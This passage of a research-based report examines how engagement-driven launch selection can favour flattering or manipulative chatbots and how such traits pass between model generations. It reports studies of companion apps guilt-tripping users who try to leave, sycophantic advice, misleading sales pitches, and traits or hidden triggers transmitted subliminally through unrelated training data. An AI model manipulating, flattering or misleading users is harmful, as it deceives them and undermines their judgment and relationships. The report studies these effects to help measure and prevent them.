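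The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou first gave the simulated people short biographies, and harmful behavior increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. When they repeated the experiment with demographic profiles covering traits such as age, education and income, it increased in 13 of 20. Misleading sales pitches and populism still increased in every comparison, but encouragement of unsafe behavior fell in three of four.

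Real people shared some of the simulated audience's preferences. When El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, they chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. These people only read the descriptions, whereas a customer who receives a case made of a different material than described can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou expect that feedback from real users might discourage fabrication.

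The experiment tested training on 1,024 items per task, not launch selection, so it is better evidence of how candidates that influence users arise than of how launch selection affects them. A company that trains several candidates on audience preferences, some more intensively than others, could easily end up with a set in which the more popular candidates also mislead people more.

### Keeping people from leaving

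*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* tested how real people respond when a chatbot tries to manipulate them as they say goodbye. The researchers first measured how often popular apps do this. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with a companion chatbot and then say it was leaving, 200 times on each of six apps. PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did.

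A spread from 0% to 59% suggests that chatbots for similar purposes can differ widely in how they influence users, but it doesn't show why. An app might manipulate users because its developers asked for it, because the model learned it in training or because engagement tests favored it. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with characters picked at random from those already popular with users, and some of these characters may have been possessive by design.

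In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. Each received one of six replies at random and could either leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. Another 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the average number of messages people in the first group sent after the reply and the second group's average rating.

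| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user leaves | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The reply that used a hint kept them for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds for the neutral reply. The hint worked by making people curious, while some of the other manipulative replies drew short, angry responses. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra chatting after any of the replies. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, people said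 again that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite.

A follow-up with 1,160 people compared the hint with a neutral goodbye after five or fifteen minutes of conversation. The hint worked equally well at both lengths, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

Openly controlling or needy replies provoked a strong backlash, and people who read them were also more inclined to warn others about the app. The hint kept people chatting longest without making them more likely to say they would quit, although they did recognize it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that selected replies by how many further messages they drew would therefore choose the hint. If it also penalized intentions to quit, it would drop the cruder tactics but still choose the hint.

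There is good evidence that such replies prolong a conversation, but much weaker evidence on whether they raise retention. The data on intentions to quit come from people who read a single exchange with an imaginary app. Someone who gets the same hint every evening for a month may tire of it or come to enjoy it.

### Advice that takes the user's side

People also ask chatbots who is right in an argument, and the chatbots often side with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51% of the time on average.

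Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a version that treated their actions as justified, and the rest to a version that treated their actions as unjustified. People who got the agreeable version rated its answers 9% better and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also had more trust in its ability and honesty.

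People whose chatbot agreed with them also felt 25% more in the right than those whose chatbot disagreed, and they were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. These effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read one reply. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

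Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI made a difference to these effects on judgment. Stanford University (2026) quotes the senior author, Dan Jurafsky, as saying that users know that chatbots flatter them. Yet many participants called the agreeable chatbot fair or objective. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants described the agreeable and critical chatbots this way about equally often.

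The difference in willingness to return is large by the standards of A/B tests. It was 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, and the margin of error implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 2. By the sample-size formula for websites, a test could detect a difference this large relative to the standard deviation with about 170 users per version, compared with millions for a typical improvement to a website. People don't always do what they say they will, but even if the effect on actual returns were a tenth as large, about 17,000 users per version would be enough.

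The main weakness is that the experiment compared the agreeable chatbot only with a harshly critical one. According to the preprint, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few companies would consider launching such a chatbot. People may have preferred the agreeable version partly because the other one scolded them, and they might have liked a tactful, balanced chatbot best. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often read neutral replies as agreement. The experiment therefore establishes that people prefer strong agreement to strong disapproval. Real launch candidates usually differ much less, and we don't know whether the preference holds for those smaller differences.

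### Why a return visit is not quite an endorsement

Companies often assume that people come back because a product is good for them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The guests ate the chips, but some may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

Their mathematical model splits a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user should leave, but each item has a probability p of making the impulsive self carry on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". Each item is worth v while the reflective self is interested and nothing afterwards, and the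 user's time is always worth W elsewhere. The expected number of items in a visit, T, and the visit's net value to the reflective self, S, are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit the user wants, and the second covers the part after it.

Suppose W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.8. With no moreishness, the user looks at five items and gains 5 units of value. The company tests two changes. One raises p to 0.8, which adds four items the user doesn't want and cuts the value to 1. The other raises q to 8/9, which keeps the user truly interested for longer and increases the value to 9. Both changes lengthen the visit from five items to nine, so a company that counts items can't tell them apart.

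If the company keeps increasing p, the visit grows to ten items, at which point it is worth nothing to the user. If p rises further, the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, visits are always longest when they are worth nothing to the user. The company in their model wants to make people happy but goes wrong because it judges their happiness by their behavior.

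Return visits are more informative than long visits in this model, because the reflective self decides whether to come back. But it comes back whenever a visit is worth more than zero, just as reliably for 1 unit of value as for 5. A return therefore shows that the product is better than nothing, but it doesn't show that the latest version is better than the one before.

With many users, some of the harm would also show up in retention. People differ in what else they could do with their time, so as p rises, those with better alternatives would leave first. Moreishness would then lengthen visits but reduce returns. This supports OpenAI's policy of paying attention to whether people come back rather than how long they stay. It also means that the sign of ρ in the launch formula can depend on which measure of engagement a company uses.

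However, the argument holds only if the reflective self knows what a visit is worth. Participants in the sycophancy experiments rated the agreeable advice as better, so they could return for it after careful thought and still be worse off. The impulsive self may also decide when to open an app, especially after a notification. And Kleinberg and colleagues leave out the way past use of an addictive product changes how much a person wants it later. In any of these cases, people could keep returning to a chatbot that does them no good.

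### Why the link could be weak or negative

The experiments with people varied how a chatbot treated them and, as far as possible, held everything else constant. In terms of Lande's equation, they estimate the selection gradient for flattery, which is flattery's separate effect on engagement. But the result of a launch depends on ρ, the correlation between flattery and engagement among candidates that also differ in everything else.

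These can have different signs. For example, usefulness and flattery might both bring people back, but a typical difference in usefulness might matter three times as much as a typical difference in flattery. If the two traits vary independently among candidates, the correlation between flattery and engagement, ρ, is 1/√10, or about 0.32. If more flattering candidates tend to be less useful, with a correlation of −1/3 between the two traits, ρ is zero. If that correlation is −0.5, ρ is about −0.19, and selecting for engagement would make the chatbot less flattering, even though flattery by itself attracts users.

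A trade-off between flattery and usefulness is plausible, because a chatbot that never contradicts users can't correct their mistakes. Training Meta's chatbot to earn hearts also made it less helpful. But flattery and usefulness can also increase together, as in OpenAI's GG, which was more flattering and better at mathematics than the version before it.

Manipulation can also drive people away, as the intentions to quit suggest. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* describes companion apps as having sessions as long as those of games but losing many users in the long run. The model of the two selves predicts this pattern for moreish products, although people may also leave because the novelty has worn off. The public reaction to HH was a similar backlash.

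A moderate amount of warmth may be good for users. Kleinberg and colleagues consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish. In the example above, suppose that raising p by 0.1 also adds 0.08 to the value of each item. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, the visit grows from five items to six and its value rises from 5 to 6. The value then falls, reaching zero when the visit is about 14 items long. Selection for engagement would help these users at first and then harm them, while the company's usage figures would rise throughout.

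The correlation probably also differs between products. Programmers soon find out if an assistant has praised code that doesn't work, so flattery should drive some users away from a programming tool. People who ask for advice about a marriage may never learn that the advice was bad. Users of a mental-health chatbot may want candor, and there was a hint of this in Ash's results. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT uses much the same model for all of these people, so its ρ depends on who uses it and for what. As more people turn to it for personal advice, the same A/B test could begin to favor more flattering candidates.

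None of these experiments measured ρ among versions that a company was considering for launch. Krueger and colleagues selected simulated recommenders for accuracy, El and Zou compared models before and after training, and Cheng and colleagues compared two extremes. Han and colleagues came closer by comparing ten versions of a Meta chatbot, but they counted hearts and didn't measure flattery or how often users returned. In Slingshot's fourth round on Ash, the most sycophantic prompt had acceptable retention, which counts against a strongly negative correlation for that product. But the round compared only four prompts, including the current one, so the data are consistent with almost any weaker correlation, positive or negative.

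## What one model passes on to the next

A launch decision affects later launches only if the next model keeps some of what users favored. OpenAI's records suggest that GPT-5 kept little of GPT-4o's manner, but Meta's show that the small gains in its early versions added up, even though each version started again from a general-purpose model. Researchers have since trained many models on other models' outputs, and their experiments help to explain the difference. Some also give rough estimates of how much one model passes on to the next, though none of these estimates comes from a commercial chatbot.

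### Weights, data and developers' choices

A habit can reach the next model by three routes:

1. Developers may go on training the launched model, so the new one starts with the old one's weights and all its habits. This route breaks if they switch to a new *base model*, meaning one that has so far only learned to continue text from a large general collection.
2. They may train the new model on data from the old one, such as its replies or users' conversations with it. This route breaks if they filter out the habit or use other data.
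3. They may keep the reward models, annotation rules and metrics that produced the habit, which can then produce it again. This route breaks if somebody revises them.

The third route is the team's own choices. If a warm candidate wins an A/B test and the team then tells its annotators to prefer warmth, a later model can turn out warm too, even if it shares no weights or data with the winner.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit that spread by the second and third routes. ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's selectable personalities, produced 2.5% of all replies but two thirds of the uses of "goblin". It used the word almost 80 times as often per reply as the other personalities did.

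The cause was a reward signal meant to make Nerdy playful. In 76% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it scored replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other replies to the same task. As mentions of these creatures became more common in training with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also found many mentions in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI's coding product needed an extra instruction to suppress them.

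OpenAI did not train a second GPT-5.5 without the goblin examples, so we can't tell how much of the habit came from old data and how much from the reward signal. OpenAI also doesn't attribute the habit to a launch decision. But the case shows that a habit can outlive the product feature that created it. This habit was also easier to trace than flattery would be, because anyone can search for the word "goblin" and no single word identifies flattery.

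### Family resemblance among open models

On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, a model's page often names the older model that its developers fine-tuned. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to draw family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models.

They used each model's metadata in place of DNA. This is a short text that lists details such as the model's license, languages and task. They counted the terms in each text, gave rare terms more weight, and scored the similarity of each pair of models from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions).

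Related models were more similar than random pairs. Two models with the same parent were also more like each other, on average, than like their parent. Random changes would have the opposite effect. If each child changed a tenth of its parent's traits at random, it would differ from its parent in 10% of them and from a sibling in up to 19%. So developers who fine-tune the same model must tend to change the same things in the same direction.

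About 15% of child models had a different license from their parent, and 23% had a different task. Of the license changes, 84% fit a single ordering that runs broadly from restrictive commercial licenses to permissive ones, and some changes appeared to breach the parent's terms. Models that supported many languages tended to have children that listed only English. The average parent's description was about twice as long as the child's.

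None of these traits is about how a model treats users. Developers enter the license in a form, so the fact that 85% of children keep it is not evidence that flattery survives training. Some of the resemblance between siblings may even come from software that fills in the same fields automatically. The study is more useful as a warning that successive chatbots may share a trait because the same pressures acted on their developers each time, rather than because the later ones inherited it.

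### Training that continues from the old weights

If developers keep the old weights, carry-over should be close to 1 unless further training works against the trait. How much further training it would take to remove the trait is less clear. In 2024, Ji and colleagues argued that language models are elastic, meaning that a little more fine-tuning can send a fine-tuned model's behavior back towards what it learned in pretraining. If so, flattery learned late in training would fade easily, and so would a late correction for it.

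*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports a related experiment on five models. The researchers edited the models either to stop refusing harmful requests or to give shorter replies, then fine-tuned them on data in which only about 0.1% of examples opposed the removal of refusals. The paper's subtitle indicates that the original behavior can recover even though fine-tuning doesn't reverse the edit to the weights, so traces of a behavior can remain in a model after the behavior itself has gone.

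The best evidence on sycophancy comes from open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three sycophancy tests on three such models. The tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' stated opinions, and protected users' self-image when giving advice. After fine-tuning on example responses, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 85% of their final values in all nine comparisons, and about 100% on average. Later preference training and reinforcement learning raised the score in four cases and lowered it in five. Ordinary further training therefore mostly leaves a sycophantic model sycophantic.

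The base models were also sycophantic, agreeing with users' opinions 71% to 72% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. A new base model therefore brings some sycophancy of its own, learned from general text. Two successive chatbots could be equally sycophantic even if nothing carried over from the first to the second.

A trait can also grow when training continues from the old weights. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. They then ran repeated cycles of preference training, each time training the latest model to prefer its own recent replies to the original model's. The trait often grew from cycle to cycle, sometimes to an extreme. When each cycle started again from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

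This growth doesn't require a carry-over above 1, because each cycle adds a new push in the same direction and the earlier ones remain in the weights. A launch decision pushes far less hard than preference training does. Roe and colleagues call sycophancy a natural candidate for such growth because users may consistently prefer agreeable replies, but their preference experiments did not include sycophancy.

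ChatGPT's updates may not work this way. OpenAI describes an update as further training of a pretrained model, not of the version it last launched. Two updates called GPT-4o may therefore share a base model but none of their later training. In that case, a habit could pass from one to the next only through the data or the developers' choices.

### Numbers that carry a love of owls

A shared base model turns out to matter a great deal for the data route. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect that they called *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

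1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it in the system prompt that it loves owls.
2. They ask it to continue thousands of short sequences of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on these sequences without the system prompt.
4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

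The student often names the owl. In one test by Feng and colleagues, a student trained on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher named the cat 87% of the time.

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student further from the teacher overall. Loosely speaking, the change that gave the teacher a preference for owls also slightly changed the numbers it produced, and a student with the same starting weights can match those numbers most easily by making part of the same change. In a model with different weights, matching the numbers has no particular connection with owls. This fits their finding that the effect generally failed between different base models.

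Later researchers disagreed about how robust the effect is. The 87% came from a student trained with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When Feng and colleagues trained all the weights on the same data, the student named the cat only 3% of the time. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded from similar results that the effect depends on this training method. They also found that it depends on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of replies under the system prompt used in its training but in only 13% without it, compared with 9% before training.

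The word "artifact" now looks too strong. Feng and colleagues found that training all the weights (full training) can also pass on the trait, but takes far more data. Tang, Anand and Paulo also observed this transfer with full training in Pythia, a small model, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). Companies have much more data than these researchers used, so full training is not much protection.

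Tang and colleagues then tested which similarities between teacher and student matter. The table shows their results for versions of Pythia that differed in their random starting weights, in the order of their pretraining data, or in both. A run counts as a success if the student favored the animal more than every student in a control group did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
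|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect can occur without a shared base model, but it almost disappears. In OLMo, another family of small models, the median gain fell less, from 9.6 points to 2.5, when both the starting weights and the pretraining text differed.

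If commercial models behave similarly, switching to a new base model would reduce carry-over through unrelated data to nearly zero. Changing only the later stages of training would not have the same effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two variants of OLMo 3, one trained to reason at length. The internal changes that represent a trait in one variant had a similar effect in the other, but this did not hold between model families.

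### Ordinary answers can cross to a new base model

To train chatbots, companies usually reuse answers to real questions rather than random numbers. These answers contain words and arguments that any model can learn from. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether such answers pass a teacher model's character to student models built on other base models.

Tang and Yen trained two versions of one model, Qwen3-32B, in opposite directions. In scenarios about running a business or similar operation, the first was more willing to risk harming people to reach its goal, and the second was more inclined to avoid that risk. Both versions then answered science and technology questions unrelated to safety, and Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that both had solved. They then trained new student models, each on the answers from just one version.

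The students came to handle harm much as their teacher did. On a test of such decisions, the cautious teacher avoided harm in 56% of scenarios and the reckless one in 25%, a gap of 31 points. The gap was 28 points among students built on an older Qwen model and 23 among those built on IBM's Granite. Dividing the students' gap by the teachers' gives a carry-over of roughly 0.9 for Qwen and 0.75 for Granite.

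These are the highest values in the study. When the teachers came from a different family, Mistral, the Granite students barely differed from one another. Carry-over through ordinary answers can therefore range from near 0 to near 0.9, and Tang and Yen did not establish why.

They had more success locating the signal. At about 2% of positions in the text, the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of training cut the gap by 29% for the Qwen students and 59% for the Granite students. A human reviewer would be very unlikely to spot these positions. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect.

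Tang and Yen also tried to correct the reckless teacher's students with preference training for safety. This made the students more cautious, but a student of the reckless teacher still avoided harm less often than a student of the original teacher given the same training.

In another test, the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored them. The gap shrank but was still 7 to 9 points. Companies often use an existing model to grade a new one, so an old chatbot could pass on part of its character as a grader even if the company deleted every word it had written.

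A rare behavior may be harder to pass on. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) gave a teacher model a hidden trigger that made it refuse requests. Students trained on the teacher's text acquired little or none of this behavior because the text contained little evidence of it, but students trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each next word often acquired it. A manipulative tactic that a chatbot uses only with lonely people late at night would likewise be rare in its answers to science questions, though less rare in logs of its conversations with lonely people.

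### Sycophancy from neutral-looking preferences

Sycophancy can pass from one model family to another. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, whose training data is public. They asked factual questions that the model could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with a remark such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time after it. The rate stayed about the same through later reinforcement learning.

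Preference training shows a model pairs of responses and makes it more likely to write the preferred one. In half of the pairs that Blank and colleagues studied, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred response and a small Qwen model wrote the rejected one. The large model was better at most things, but it was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. When they trained a model on these pairs alone, its sycophancy rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's responses were preferred, the rate was 0.6%.

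The responses were identical in both cases, so the labels must have caused the difference. But the data contained no open sycophancy of this kind. Users corrected a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 examples, and none of the preferred replies gave in to a false correction. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible did not reduce the sycophancy, because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

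Yang and colleagues tested the same versions of OLMo 3 and found a much smaller change at this stage, from 60.5% to 63.8% on the most similar test. The difference may be because their test used up to four increasingly forceful objections, and a model that already gives in most of the time under heavy pressure has less room to get worse. The swapped labels are strong evidence that preference data can pass on sycophancy, but the results from Yang and colleagues suggest that it is not usually the source of most of a model's sycophancy.

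Chatbot companies can run a risk through the ordinary practice of training a new model to prefer their current chatbot's responses to those of an older or smaller model. The new model will learn whatever distinguishes the two sets of responses. If the current chatbot won its last launch partly by being more agreeable, the new model may become more agreeable too, even if it is built on a new base model. Blank and colleagues found a smaller increase when the responses came from a mixture of many models, and when they trained only on the preferred responses.

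None of these experiments tested whether emotional pressure or persuasion passes from one model to the next. Sycophancy is the closest trait that has been measured, and the student models in the study by Blank and colleagues were small by commercial standards.

### Ten generations in a row

Most experiments so far cover a single handover, but carry-over has its main effect over many. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, ran the owl experiment as a chain. They fine-tuned a model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the base model on numbers it generated, trained another fresh copy on numbers from that student, and so on for ten generations. Nobody selected for the owl preference between generations, so the chain measures transmission alone.

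When asked to choose an animal, the first teacher always mentioned owls. Its student mentioned them in 56% of replies, and the tenth generation in 21%. The first step differs from the others because only the first teacher had trained on text about owls. Over the nine later steps, average retention works out to 0.90 per generation, the same as in the middle row of the earlier table of illustrative launches.

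Retention rose from an average of 0.86 over the earlier steps to 0.93 over the later ones. A measurement of the models' internal activity showed an even slower decline, close to a power law in which the measured value falls about 7% each time the number of generations doubles. The launch formula instead assumes that every round removes the same share. If each launch's contribution faded by a power law this slow, the total would never level off. Ten generations are too few to establish that the decline continues this way, and Vo and colleagues can't tell whether the trait eventually disappears.

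The figure of 0.90 is also a favorable case. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because the teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. In a fourth chain, whose teacher differed from the others only in its random seed, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter removed almost everything and the trait disappeared immediately.

The tenth generation also stopped mentioning owls when Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, although the internal trace remained. When they added that trace to the activity of an untreated model, that model began to mention owls even without the system prompt. A company that tested for an inherited habit under only one prompt could therefore miss it, and a later change of prompt might bring the habit back.

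A trait can last longer when the text displays it openly. Roe and colleagues ran chains in which each model gave advice to users and a fresh copy of the original model trained on that advice. With enough data, the mystical tone held steady for at least 20 cycles, so its carry-over was about 1. With less data, traits often faded within a few cycles. Sycophancy, one of the seven traits they tested, grew in one run. When they repeated the later cycles with new random seeds, it grew in 5 of 10 attempts, but when they also retrained the first model, it never grew. In the rare chains of this kind where a trait grew, the models usually began to write badly, which a company would notice.

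These chains help to explain why Meta's small gains added up. Meta trained each new version on its predecessor's conversations, and the two shared a base model for much of the series. Both conditions favor high carry-over. The chatbot's use of emojis increased even though the reward model couldn't detect them, which is also consistent with high carry-over. OpenAI has not said how much GPT-4o data went into GPT-5, or whether the two share a base model. Low carry-over between them could be due to a new base model or, equally, to a decision to train against flattery.

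### How a company could measure carry-over

No company has published a figure for carry-over in a commercial chatbot, and outsiders can't calculate one. They can send the same questions to old versions that are still available, but that shows only how much the product changed, not what the new model would have been like without the old one. Companies have the old weights and data, but most have had little reason to train a model twice to find out. A high figure could also embarrass a company facing lawsuits over flattery.

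The first step would be to archive every launched version, along with the losing candidates, and test them all on a fixed set of conversations that includes long ones and several system prompts. The same judge should score every version, because a change of judge could look like a change in the chatbot. OpenAI could do this for GG, the flattering version it restored, and for each update before and after it.

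The second step is to train two siblings. One learns from the latest version's replies and conversations as usual. The other learns from the same amount of data from an older or losing version that flatters less, in reply to the same users' questions. Simply leaving the data out would be a poor comparison, because the second sibling would then also have less training. Everything else, including the base model and the reward signals, stays the same. Carry-over through the data is then

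c = (difference between the siblings) / (difference between the versions that supplied their data)

Suppose that the latest version flatters users in 10% of replies and the older one in 4%. The sibling trained on the latest version's data flatters in 8%, and the sibling trained on the older version's data in 5%. Carry-over is the 3-point gap between the siblings divided by the 6-point gap between the versions, or 0.5. Because the new model would have flattered users in 5% of replies even with the older version's data, comparing only the latest version's 10% with its successor's 8% would overstate how much flattery was passed on.

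This is close to how breeders compare the offspring of parents that score high and low on a trait. Tang and Yen's experiment had the same structure, and Meta's comparison of prompts from newer and older conversations came close to it. Scoring Meta's two models for flattery as well would have taken little extra work.

The other two routes need separate comparisons. For the weights, a company can run the fixed test before and after each stage of further training, as Yang and colleagues did. For the developers' choices, it can train sibling models with the old and new reward models, or with different models as graders. Most of this work can be done in the later stages of training, without repeating pretraining.

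The estimate would still be rough. With 10,000 replies from each model in the example, random variation between replies alone gives a 95% range of about 0.37 to 0.63. Repeating the training with a different random seed could move the result further, so a company would need several pairs of siblings. If the two older versions differed by only one percentage point, the result would be almost meaningless. Data from an extreme candidate would help, such as the prompt under which Ash was sycophantic in almost 14% of messages, as long as the company tested that candidate with simulated users.

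Carry-over needs to be measured most precisely when it is high. At 0.9, the accumulated shift can never exceed ten launches' worth of gain, while at 0.97 it can reach 33. Distinguishing the two takes a long chain of models rather than a single handover, because after ten generations 35% of the original difference would remain in the first case and 74% in the second. A company could run such a chain on small models in a few weeks, without exposing any users to it.
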